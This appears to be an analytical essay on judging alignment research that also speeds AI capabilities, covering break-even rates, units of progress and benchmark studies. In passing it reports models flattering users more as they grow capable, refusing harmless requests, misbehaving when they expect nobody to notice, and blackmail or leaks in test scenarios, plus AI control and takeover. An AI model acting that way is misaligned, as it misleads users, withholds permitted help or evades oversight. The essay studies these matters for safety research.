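# The "one unit for one unit" argument: judging alignment research that also speeds AI capabilities

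## The argument and what it assumes

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes them able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Many people concerned with AI safety want alignment to keep pace with capabilities, because they fear what a very capable system might do if nobody knew how to direct it. But much alignment research also speeds up capabilities, so researchers and the foundations and companies that fund them have to judge whether a given project leaves the world better off.

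A common way to judge alignment research that also speeds up capabilities is to compare how much progress it brings in each. The one-for-one argument is a permissive form of this comparison. Under this argument, a project that adds equal amounts of alignment and capabilities progress is good on balance, because alignment is by far the smaller field and gains more from the addition.

### How one piece of research advances both

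Alignment and capability overlap partly because of how they are defined. Someone who asks an AI system to work out a tax bill wants the right figure, so a system that makes fewer mistakes is both more capable and closer to what that person intends. But the overlap is limited. Cheaper computer chips make AI systems more capable without making them more honest, and a highly competent system could still work against the people using it.

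Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, is a good example. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) uses board games to illustrate the problem. People can easily see why a program for noughts and crosses makes its move, but not why AlphaGo, which plays the far harder game of Go, makes a particular one. A tool that exposed AlphaGo's reasons would let an overseer check them, but it would also show an engineer where the system was weak and perhaps how to build a stronger one. According to the post, many people regard interpretability as essential to safety, but it can also raise the risk from AI by helping developers improve capabilities.

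Safety researchers call that unwanted help a capabilities externality: the capabilities progress that a safety project causes as a side effect. Its size varies between projects and can sometimes be measured. Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), recommend checking whether a safety method also raises scores that track general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. One of their examples is anomaly detection, in which a model notices inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate models tend to be better at this anyway, so a laboratory could improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate model, which would also advance capabilities. But some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy. Researchers don't need the one-for-one argument to justify these methods, because it is meant for projects whose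 externality is substantial and hard to remove.

### Why faster capabilities might be a cost

More capable AI systems are useful, but the argument counts faster capability progress as a drawback because it leaves less time for safety work. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* distinguishes the capability frontier, which is what the most advanced systems can do, from the safety range, which is how much capability developers can handle safely. To stay safe, developers must either widen the safety range fast enough or slow the frontier down. A discovery that brings the frontier forward by a month therefore leaves a month less to widen the safety range, unless the discovery also widens it.

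*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) above 10% should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as obviously bad. The post allows that circumstances may sometimes require it, but asks for far stronger evidence than people usually offer. It does not accept excuses such as the claim that others would do the same work shortly afterwards.

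Some of the potential harm from speeding up capabilities has nothing to do with alignment. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* warns that extremely rapid technological change would bring many other problems, with little time to respond to them, and that a small lead in capabilities could become a decisive advantage over rivals. Alignment progress does not obviously prevent these harms, since even a perfectly obedient system would concentrate power in the hands of whoever developed it first.

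Concerns like these motivate the policy of differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a textbook page, describes it as speeding up safety features while slowing the more dangerous ones. Because the policy is about the order in which technologies arrive, a project that speeds up both kinds satisfies it only if the protective kind advances relative to the dangerous kind. The one-for-one argument amounts to a claim that this happens even when the two gains are equal.

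Not everyone agrees that speeding up capabilities is harmful. The post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* argues that if the world held capabilities research back, the delayed advances might come in a sudden spurt, with no time to learn from them, whereas doing the work now would give alignment researchers more time to study realistic systems. An alignment tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safe, and it is negative when the safety property improves performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that since highly capable AI is coming anyway, properties that make a system both safe and capable are welcome, because they steer developers away from systems that are capable and unsafe.

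Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves call the overall effects of increased capabilities on safety mixed. Somebody who thought the effects were good, or even neutral, could approve of almost any project with some alignment value without weighing it against the project's capabilities gains. The one-for-one argument matters to people who accept that capabilities progress does some harm to safety and want to know whether a particular project is still worth doing.

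### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Alignment progress and capabilities progress come in comparable units, so that it makes sense to speak of equal amounts.
2. Alignment is much the smaller field.
3. A unit of progress therefore matters more in alignment than in capabilities.
4. So a project that adds one unit to each does more good than harm.

An example with invented numbers shows the argument's appeal. Suppose the world's researchers produce 10 units of alignment progress and 100 units of capabilities progress in a year. A project that adds one unit to each raises the year's alignment progress by 10% and its capabilities progress by 1%. The world then gets about 10.9 units of alignment progress for every 100 units of capabilities progress, up from 10. The project would still improve this ratio if the evaluator had overlooked four units of capabilities progress,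 because alignment progress would grow by 10% and capabilities progress by only 5%.

Proportions are not the only support for the argument. One more result may change little in a crowded field, where many teams chase the same improvements, but the same effort in a sparse field may open a line of work that nobody else was about to start. Alignment researchers who avoided all capabilities externalities would also have to leave many real faults alone, because fixing almost any fault that troubles users of present systems makes those systems more useful.

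The weak point is the "therefore" in the third step, because a unit of progress isn't necessarily worth more in a smaller field. The inference holds if safety depends on the ratio between the two running totals, which is the unstated assumption behind the percentages above, or if results in the larger field have sharply diminishing returns. It may fail if safety depends on finishing a certain amount of alignment work before capabilities reach a dangerous level. Then the important quantity is how much work remains on each side, and a small field may still be very far from done.

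Gooen and Shovelain built a model of this kind in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). ("FAI" is friendly AI, an older term for a general AI whose values people would favour.) They accepted something close to the first premise, measuring both kinds of research in units "not precisely defined but … directly comparable". They also thought it likely that far more work remained on friendliness than on general AI. Under those assumptions, an equal trade does harm because it completes a larger share of the remaining capabilities work than of the remaining alignment work. People who agree on the units and on alignment being the smaller field can therefore still reach opposite verdicts on the same project.

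### Two for one, and dual use as a ratio

The best-known objection to this style of reasoning targets a more cautious trade. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on alignment theory, reports hearing researchers say that their work is good on net because it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares also calls this argument "two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress". Soares thinks that in most such cases the research does more harm than good, chiefly because some alignment work has to be done in sequence, so adding researchers cannot make up for lost years. However, Soares expects that if things go well, it will mostly be because of major alignment progress, and is fairly favorable towards some theoretical projects that might also advance capabilities.

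The one-for-one argument is the equal-trade case of the reasoning Soares describes. The break-even rate is the least alignment progress per unit of capabilities progress at which a project does no net harm. Someone who defends an equal trade must believe that this rate is one or lower, while someone who defends two for one need only believe that it is two or lower, which is a weaker claim. If Soares is right that two for one usually falls short, then one for one usually does too. But a successful defence of two for one would not show that an equal trade is acceptable.

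Both versions depend on treating dual use, meaning serving harmful as well as beneficial ends, as a matter of degree. *Dual useness is a ratio* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends this view for prosaic alignment, which is alignment work on current kinds of AI system using methods close to ordinary machine learning. It argues that most such techniques bring advanced AI somewhat nearer and also make success somewhat more likely, and that it is a mistake to reduce this to a yes or a no. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, is both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, and the useful dispute is over the ratio between the two.

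This is an improvement on sorting projects into two bins. But the post's ratio is between effects on the world (time lost and chance of success gained), while the ratio in the one-for-one argument is between amounts of research. To estimate the effects of a given amount of research, a judge has to know what the research makes possible and who will use it, and two projects with the same number of units may differ greatly in both.

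A ratio also leaves out how much progress a project makes. A project that produces one unit of alignment progress and no capabilities progress has the best possible ratio, but one that produces ten units of alignment and one of capabilities may well do more good. The ratio is therefore enough to determine whether a project clears the break-even rate, but not to choose which of several projects to fund.

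### An invented project

Suppose a small team develops a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning. The model works through a problem in written steps. A second program reads the steps, marks the first error, and attaches an explanation that a person can check.

The program helps with alignment because an overseer can use it to discover that the model reached a correct answer by a shortcut that would fail elsewhere, or that one of its steps serves a purpose the user never asked for. But a developer can also run it over thousands of worked solutions, discard the faulty ones and train the next model on the rest. That model will probably solve harder problems and waste less computing time on false starts. An evaluator therefore credits the method with one unit of alignment progress and one unit of capabilities progress. If the rest of the world produces 10 units of alignment progress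 and 100 of capabilities progress in the year, as in the illustration above, the project easily passes under the one-for-one argument.

Whether the project deserves a pass depends on several further steps. Calculating the break-even rate tests the inference that a unit of progress is worth more in a smaller field. The project passed above when compared with a year's output, but it may fail when compared with the work still to be done. Deciding what counts as a unit tests the premise that the two kinds of progress are comparable, since the evaluator's one unit of alignment and one unit of capabilities may not measure the same kind of thing. Accounting for time and the order of discoveries tests the inference about value again, because a better error-finder may not make up for the months lost by speeding up capabilities.

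The premise that alignment is the smaller field has to hold for this particular project. Error-finding may be neglected, or commercial developers may already be working hard on it because customers dislike errors. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate the project's additional progress, meaning the results that would not have happened without it. That estimate could reduce either or both of the evaluator's figures.

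The conclusion can fail even if every premise holds. A method that catches errors may lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, or make AI failures rarer and the public less worried, and neither effect appears in a count of research units. The scores of one and one also deserve some suspicion if the evaluator belongs to the team or hopes to fund it.

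## Calculating the break-even rate

The one-for-one argument is strongest as a claim about time. Alignment is ready when people know how to direct a very capable AI system safely. Dangerous AI arrives when a system exists that could cause a catastrophe if nobody knew how to direct it. In this simple picture, the world is safe if alignment is ready first, so a project does good if it lengthens alignment's lead or reduces its lag behind dangerous AI.

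### Counting in days

Let the world's researchers produce a units of alignment progress and c units of capabilities progress each year. A project then adds g_A units of alignment progress and g_C units of capabilities progress. The extra alignment progress saves the field g_A/a years of work, so alignment is ready that much sooner. In the same way, the extra capabilities progress brings dangerous AI forward by g_C/c years. Alignment's lead therefore changes by

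g_A/a − g_C/c years,

which is positive when

g_A/g_C > a/c.

On this test, which can be called the days test, the break-even rate is a/c. To use it, an evaluator needs to know how fast the two fields move relative to each other, but not how much work remains in either field or when the two dates will fall.

The invented error-finding project scored one unit each for alignment and capabilities. As an illustration, this calculation uses a = 20 and c = 400, which makes alignment smaller relative to capabilities than the earlier figures of 10 and 100 did. One unit is a twentieth of a year's alignment output, so alignment is ready about 18 days sooner. It is a four-hundredth of a year's capabilities output, so dangerous AI arrives about 0.9 days sooner. Alignment gains about 17 days overall. The break-even rate is 1 to 20, so the project would do no net harm even if it produced 20 units of capabilities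 progress for its one unit of alignment progress.

The days test always gives the same result as the earlier comparison of percentages, because both depend only on whether g_A/g_C is greater than a/c. To defend an equal trade, it is enough to show that a is smaller than c.

The formula treats a project's results as a single addition to each field, but a tool can also change how fast other people work. If dangerous AI was two years away and developers used the error-finder to raise annual capabilities output by 1%, from 400 units to 404, dangerous AI would arrive about 7 days sooner instead of 0.9. Similarly, a tool that speeds up the whole alignment field saves more time when the field has more work left to do. For a method that other researchers will use every day, these effects on speed may well matter more than the units in the original result.

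### How much smaller alignment is

Nobody can measure a/c directly while people disagree about what a unit is. The available figures are for computing power and staff, which are inputs to research and only a rough guide to how much progress it produces.

The most useful recent figure comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes letting the public see how AI companies divide their computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. If all the rest went to capabilities, the ratio of safety to capabilities was about 1 to 16. The estimate covers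 only one week at one company. Other companies may devote less to safety, since Anthropic's chief executive has publicly called for slower AI development.

Staff numbers also suggest a large imbalance. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the count behind the column as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat points out that the count has no clear definition of safety work. The other employees also include people who do no research, such as sales staff and lawyers, so the imbalance among researchers is probably smaller than the percentage suggests.

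Older estimates for the whole world are more lopsided. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were around 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* used a looser figure of 300,000 AI workers to 300 in alignment, or 1,000 to 1. These are guesses, and they are several years old.

Publications offer another way to compare the fields. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort the titles of companies' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other work. It warns against comparing companies too closely, because some list their papers in an index while others put blog posts on their front pages. A company that publishes its safety work but keeps its best capabilities results secret would also appear more devoted to safety than it is.

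Each of these figures also depends on how one counts work that serves both purposes. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities, and deliberately lean towards counting doubtful work as capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, count any computing that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Under that rule, the error-finder would count entirely as capabilities. Larsen and Dean illustrate their scheme with a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research and 4% on other research. This is also a ratio of 1 to 16, but the numbers only illustrate what a disclosure might look like, so they aren't further evidence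 for Anthropic's figure.

Despite these problems, every estimate puts the resources going to alignment well below those going to capabilities. If a researcher or an hour of computing produced about as much progress in alignment as in capabilities, a/c would be far below one, and an equal trade would easily pass the days test.

A more serious objection is that most capabilities research may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* gives the example of robustness, a model's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. The post counts only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML 2022, a major machine learning conference, and notes that many of them concerned present-day products. Alignment researchers choose problems that matter for very advanced systems, so their results are also more likely than average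 to help someone build one. The author guesses that the relevant group of competing researchers numbers only about 10.

Counting only that group could reverse the verdict. Suppose dangerous AI depends on a single line of work that advances by 10 units a year, and the error-finder adds one unit to it. Dangerous AI then arrives about 37 days sooner, which outweighs the 18 days that alignment gains. The break-even rate rises from 1:20 to 2:1. An evaluator should therefore compare a project's capabilities progress with the research that determines when dangerous AI arrives, rather than with the total number of people employed in AI.

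### Measuring against the work that remains

Gooen and Shovelain, whose model counts the work still to be done, called the amount of friendliness research remaining, divided by the amount of general AI research remaining, the friendliness ratio. In the terms of this section, if R_A units of alignment work and R_C units of capabilities work remain, the ratio is R_A/R_C. Their test requires a project to do better than this ratio:

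g_A/g_C > R_A/R_C.

This is the same as requiring g_A/R_A to be greater than g_C/R_C, so a project passes if it completes a larger share of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capabilities work. The project leaves R_A − g_A units of alignment work and R_C − g_C units of capabilities work, and the ratio of alignment work to capabilities work falls only if the alignment work shrinks by a larger share.

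The test can be very strict. In one of Gooen and Shovelain's examples, 2,000 units of friendliness research and 20 units of general AI research remain, so the break-even rate is 100. A project that produced 20 units of friendliness research for every unit of general AI research would make matters worse. In another example, 2,000 and 200 units remain, so the break-even rate is 10. A mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 passes, but a simulation of a rat with a ratio of 6 fails.

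Suppose, again for illustration, that R_A = 1,000 and R_C = 800. The error-finder completes 0.1% of the remaining alignment work and 0.125% of the remaining capabilities work, so it fails the remaining-work test. The break-even rate on this test is 1.25 to 1, which is 25 times the rate of 1 to 20 on the days test.

The two tests disagree because the two dates are so far apart. At 20 units a year, researchers need 50 years to finish the alignment work. At 400 units a year, dangerous AI arrives in two years. Alignment is therefore 48 years late, and the project shortens that delay by about 17 days. It also raises the amount of alignment work completed when dangerous AI arrives from 40 of the 1,000 units to about 41. If everyone else carries on exactly as before, the days test is right about the direction of the effect.

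But the remaining-work test is better at showing whether projects of this kind could ever be enough. Gooen and Shovelain approached this through a second model, in which an organisation sets out to guarantee that friendly AI comes first. If the organisation adds x_A units of alignment progress and x_C units of capabilities progress each year, alignment is ready first when

R_A/(a + x_A) < R_C/(c + x_C).

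Rearranging this gives

x_A > (R_A/R_C) × x_C + (R_A/R_C) × c − a.

With the illustrative numbers, the organisation would have to produce more than 480 units of alignment progress a year even if it produced no capabilities progress at all. That is 24 times the present output of the field. It would also need another 1.25 units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress it released. If all its projects resembled the error-finder, it could never meet this condition, however many it carried out:

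| Units added to each field per year | Alignment ready in | Dangerous AI arrives in | Alignment late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 years | 2 years | 48 years |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 1.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 1,000 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |

Further one-for-one trades keep reducing how late alignment is, but they never make it on time, because more alignment work than capabilities work remains and each trade takes the same amount from both. A defender of the one-for-one argument could reply that being five months late is far better than being 48 years late, since governments might manage to hold AI back for five months. That is reasonable, but the same research would also bring dangerous AI forward from two years away to seven months, which leaves much less time to arrange any delay.

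The result depends on the illustrative values of R_A and R_C, and real values are even harder to estimate than the relative size of the fields. If alignment needed only 400 more units and dangerous AI needed 800, the break-even rate would be 0.5 and the error-finder would pass both tests. One commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's post thought something like this might be true at first, reasoning that researchers could turn the problem of friendliness into an ordinary problem of general AI with less work than building general AI itself. But the commenter expected that, at a later stage, more friendliness work than general AI work would remain. If so, an equal trade might be acceptable now but harmful later.

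Gooen and Shovelain's second model counts only the capabilities progress that reaches the group that eventually builds general AI. Safety organisations could therefore share risky results among themselves without the same harm, as long as nothing leaked. For the error-finder, g_C would be smaller if the team could show the tool to a few trusted overseers without describing how to train a model with it.

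### When a few days matter

If safety depends only on whether alignment is solved before AGI arrives, a gain of 17 days changes the outcome only when alignment would otherwise have been less than 17 days late. In a toy example from Soares's *A note about differential technological development*, part of the alignment work takes 25 years however many people join in, and AGI is 26 years away. Research that brings AGI forward by two years is then fatal. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would still leave enough time, and if it were 10 years away, the work would be too late anyway.

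Evaluators don't know either date, so they have to estimate the chance that the dates fall close enough together for the days gained to matter. Suppose an evaluator's uncertainty about alignment's lead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. If the curve is centred on the two dates coinciding, a gain of 17 days raises the chance of success by about 0.19 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 530, which would be a remarkable achievement for one small team. If the curve is centred on alignment being 48 years late, the same gain raises the chance by about two in a hundred million.

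This also helps settle which break-even rate to use. Alignment is ready after R_A/a years and dangerous AI arrives after R_C/c years. When these are equal, R_A/R_C equals a/c, so the days test and the remaining-work test have the same break-even rate. The tests therefore agree in exactly the cases where a few days could change the outcome. The remaining-work test is stricter than the days test if alignment is running late and more lenient if it is running early.

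The shared rate depends on what the evaluator is unsure about. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the fields will keep producing 20 units of alignment and 400 of capabilities a year, but doesn't know how much work remains. The dates can then be close only if alignment needs about a twentieth as much work as capabilities, so the break-even rate is 1 unit of alignment for every 20 of capabilities, and the error-finder passes. If the evaluator is instead confident that 1,000 units of alignment and 800 of capabilities remain, but doesn't know how fast each field will move, the dates can be close only if alignment comes to produce 1.25 units for every unit of capabilities. That becomes the break-even rate, and the error-finder fails. Most evaluators are unsure about both and have to average over the possibilities. But anyone who thinks alignment can succeed only if the field expands enormously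 should lean towards the stricter rate, because the project's results will matter only if that expansion happens.

Some researchers reject the idea of a single finishing line. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the chance of catastrophe as building up while AI companies work towards more capable systems. Safety knowledge lowers the danger from the time it is gained, so an early result is useful even if alignment is never completely ready. Slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also means the world spends longer at each dangerous level. In this kind of model, even a few days always have some effect on the risk.

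Gan's results also suggest that pessimism need not make safety work pointless. One policy in the model moves computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case and from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic one, so the pessimistic case gains more percentage points. The policy roughly halves the accumulated danger in both cases, but if the chance of catastrophe had started at 99.9%, halving the danger would still leave a chance of about 97%. Extreme pessimism therefore reduces the value of safety work here too, though far more gradually than in a model with a finishing line. Taking computing power from customers also doesn't change when capabilities arrive in Gan's model, so a funder may be able to support alignment without speeding up capabilities.

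A commenter on Soares's note made a rough estimate of the value of time in another way. The commenter thought the important period begins when people understand the basic form AGI will take and ends when it becomes strongly superintelligent. Each doubling of this period could be worth about 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If the period lasts two years, shortening it by 0.9 days loses between 0.001% and 0.002% of the future's value. This is a tiny fraction of a very large value, and an evaluator would still have to compare it with the value of the alignment progress.

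The break-even calculation hardly matters if alignment is running decades late. Larsen and Dean estimate that if companies limited capabilities research to 15% of their computing power from January 2027, they would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think even this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to adopt stronger and more lasting policies. Anyone who agrees with them has little reason to approve or reject the error-finder because of 17 days. A project matters then if it greatly reduces the remaining alignment work, makes the whole field much faster, or helps to bring about a much longer delay.

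## Deciding what counts as a unit

The days test converts alignment and capabilities progress into time before comparing them. An evaluator could therefore measure alignment in one unit and capabilities in another, as long as each unit is the same for the project and its field. The test doesn't need the premise that the two kinds of progress come in comparable units.

"One for one" means nothing unless the units are comparable. Halving the alignment unit would turn the error-finder into a two-for-one project and move the break-even rate from 1:20 to 1:10, even though neither the project nor the world had changed.

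### Three candidate units

Evaluators could count progress in researcher-years, benchmark gains, or reductions in the chance of catastrophe. With illustrative numbers, the error-finder's break-even rate differs for each unit.

One reason to count in researcher-years is that staff numbers are the easiest to find. The team's own hours can't be used to compare the two results, because the same hours produced both. The evaluator could instead estimate how much ordinary work the method saves other people. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 20,000 on capabilities, and the error-finder saves 50 researcher-years in each field. Each saving is the same fraction of its field's yearly work as before, so the break-even rate is still 1:20. This unit favours the one-for-one argument because the size of the fields determines the rate. Counting this way also gives a year spent on a dead end the same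 weight as a year that produced a breakthrough.

A benchmark is a standard test that gives a model a score. Suppose the error-finder raises a model's scores by two points on an alignment benchmark and two points on a capabilities benchmark. Suppose also that in a typical year, all the world's research raises alignment scores by 30 points and capabilities scores by 20. The error-finder then moves alignment research ahead by about 24 days, but dangerous AI arrives about 37 days sooner. Breaking even would take three points of alignment for every two points of capabilities, so equal gains on the two benchmarks are a net loss.

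Alignment is still a tiny field in this example, but its scores rise quickly, as can happen in practice. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) an automated audit in which one model tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the outcome. The models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 did much better on it than those released in May.

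The chance of catastrophe is the unit closest to what people care about. If the error-finder's alignment result lowers that chance by 0.01 percentage points and its capabilities result raises it by the same amount, the project does no net good or harm. In this unit the break-even rate is 1:1 whatever the size of the fields, so the one-for-one argument is false.

Nobody can measure such small changes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, puts the chance that scaling up pre-trained models would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. The newer range is 400 times as wide as the effect the evaluator is looking for. A project's value in this unit also depends on how close the two dates are likely to be, as the bell-curve example showed.

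### Alignment as a property of AI systems

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems. A model can be more or less capable, and its goals can be closer to or further from what people want. It doesn't follow that a piece of research contains a certain amount of each.

Ngo thinks classifying research by its effects is generally very hard, because important results tend to be useful in unforeseen ways. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws that govern objects on Earth. In another of Ngo's examples, which is very close to the error-finder, AI critics can catch both a model's misbehaviour and mistakes in training data. Catching those mistakes will matter more as people find it harder to label AI outputs correctly without help.

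Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how AI is likely to go wrong. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they will consider useless or harmful. So two evaluators could agree on everything the error-finder does and still give it different alignment scores.

Ngo adds that most machine learning research should count as neither alignment nor capabilities, because it improves performance in a fairly narrow area and probably won't generalise very far. Ngo calls this applications research and thinks some popular headcounts of the two fields are very misleading because they include it. This is another reason to compare a project only with the research that determines when dangerous AI arrives.

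Instead of sorting projects by their effects, Ngo suggests favouring two traits. One is a focus on the worst case, meaning rare misbehaviour that may appear mainly when a model expects nobody to notice. The other is a scientific approach, especially one that Ngo calls cognitivist because it studies what happens inside a model. Behaviourist science studies only what the model does. Ngo combines the traits in a grid, with an example of research in each cell:

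| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. AI control means stopping a possibly misaligned model from doing damage, and agent foundations is the theory of goal-directed systems. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner and capabilities research as work near the top-left corner, with a spectrum in between.

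The error-finder is a form of scalable oversight, so it falls in the centre of the grid. The team could use the grid to find ways to improve the project, such as concentrating on rare, deliberate errors and on what happens inside the model when it makes them. But the grid provides no quantities for the break-even formula.

In the comments, one reader proposed different axes, preferring to ask whether research explains an underlying mechanism, since research on a model's internals can still be superficial. The reader also wanted research to cover the human side of alignment because people are confused about their own preferences. The reader conceded that deep research helps capabilities too, but favored it because shallow work is often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

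Another reader wanted to define alignment research by the researcher's goal, as work done mainly to make AI aligned. Ngo objected that training a frontier model to study it would then count as alignment research. For judging a trade, this objection seems decisive to anyone who worries about speed, because training the model brings dangerous AI just as close whatever the researcher's intentions.

### Safety scores that follow capability

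If alignment and capabilities are properties of AI systems, an evaluator can try to measure them in the systems themselves. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capabilities benchmarks don't.

They began with a general capabilities score. For 26 chat models, they collected results on 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If z_ij is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capabilities score is

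S_i = Σ_j w_j z_ij.

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical, 0 means that there is no relation, and −1 means that the order is reversed. Pairs of capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure was hard to tell apart from another capabilities test. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

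| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions, used in oversight research | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Stating confidence accurately | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
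| Ethical conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capabilities closely. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The benchmarks with negative figures measured problems that got worse as capabilities improved. More capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons.

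Small details of a benchmark can matter a great deal. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score. If q is the model's confidence in an answer and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, the Brier score is the average of

(p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The left-hand term is calibration error. The right-hand term shrinks as p approaches 1, so a model can improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right. The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure that used only the calibration term.

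Given these findings, the team would be counting its capabilities result twice if it offered a higher GPQA score as its alignment result. Ren and colleagues also complain that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to describe feedback on a model's steps and better performance in mathematics. A developer who used the error-finder to filter solutions for training a model would be doing much the same thing.

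But the correlations come from comparing different models. They show that stronger models tend to score higher on a test, which doesn't prove that every technique for raising the score works by making models stronger. Ren and colleagues accept that even the Brier score may be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model. A tool that caught deliberate deception could also be valuable without affecting GPQA scores.

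An evaluator also needs to know how many points of safety usually accompany a point of capability, which a correlation doesn't measure. Suppose the figure is 0.8. The error-finder's two points of capabilities then account for 1.6 of its two alignment points, leaving 0.4 that an equally capable model would not normally have had. The same deduction reduces the field's 30 alignment points a year to 14, because its 20 points of capabilities account for 16 of them. Alignment then gains about 10 days instead of 24, while dangerous AI still arrives 37 days sooner.

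### No single scale for alignment

More recent studies have also found that safety benchmarks often disagree with each other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on ethics benchmarks rose with capabilities, as Ren and colleagues had found, but scores for privacy and for avoiding unsafe behaviour tended to fall. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones.

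The grading method also affected the results. In one analysis, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared an answer format than if they tested the same concept. The accuracy score from BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation in the results, while three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests, and it was almost unrelated to the ability that TruthfulQA measures.

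The disagreement extends to agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. It ranked last at recognising when a record of another agent's actions was harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the tasks.

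The correlation between safety and capability also depends on which models researchers choose. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, but it weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

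A single alignment unit is therefore hard to defend. An evaluator who combines several benchmarks has to choose how much weight to give each one, and that choice can change the error-finder's score. If the tool made a model more honest but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, the tool's alignment score could be positive or negative depending on the weights.

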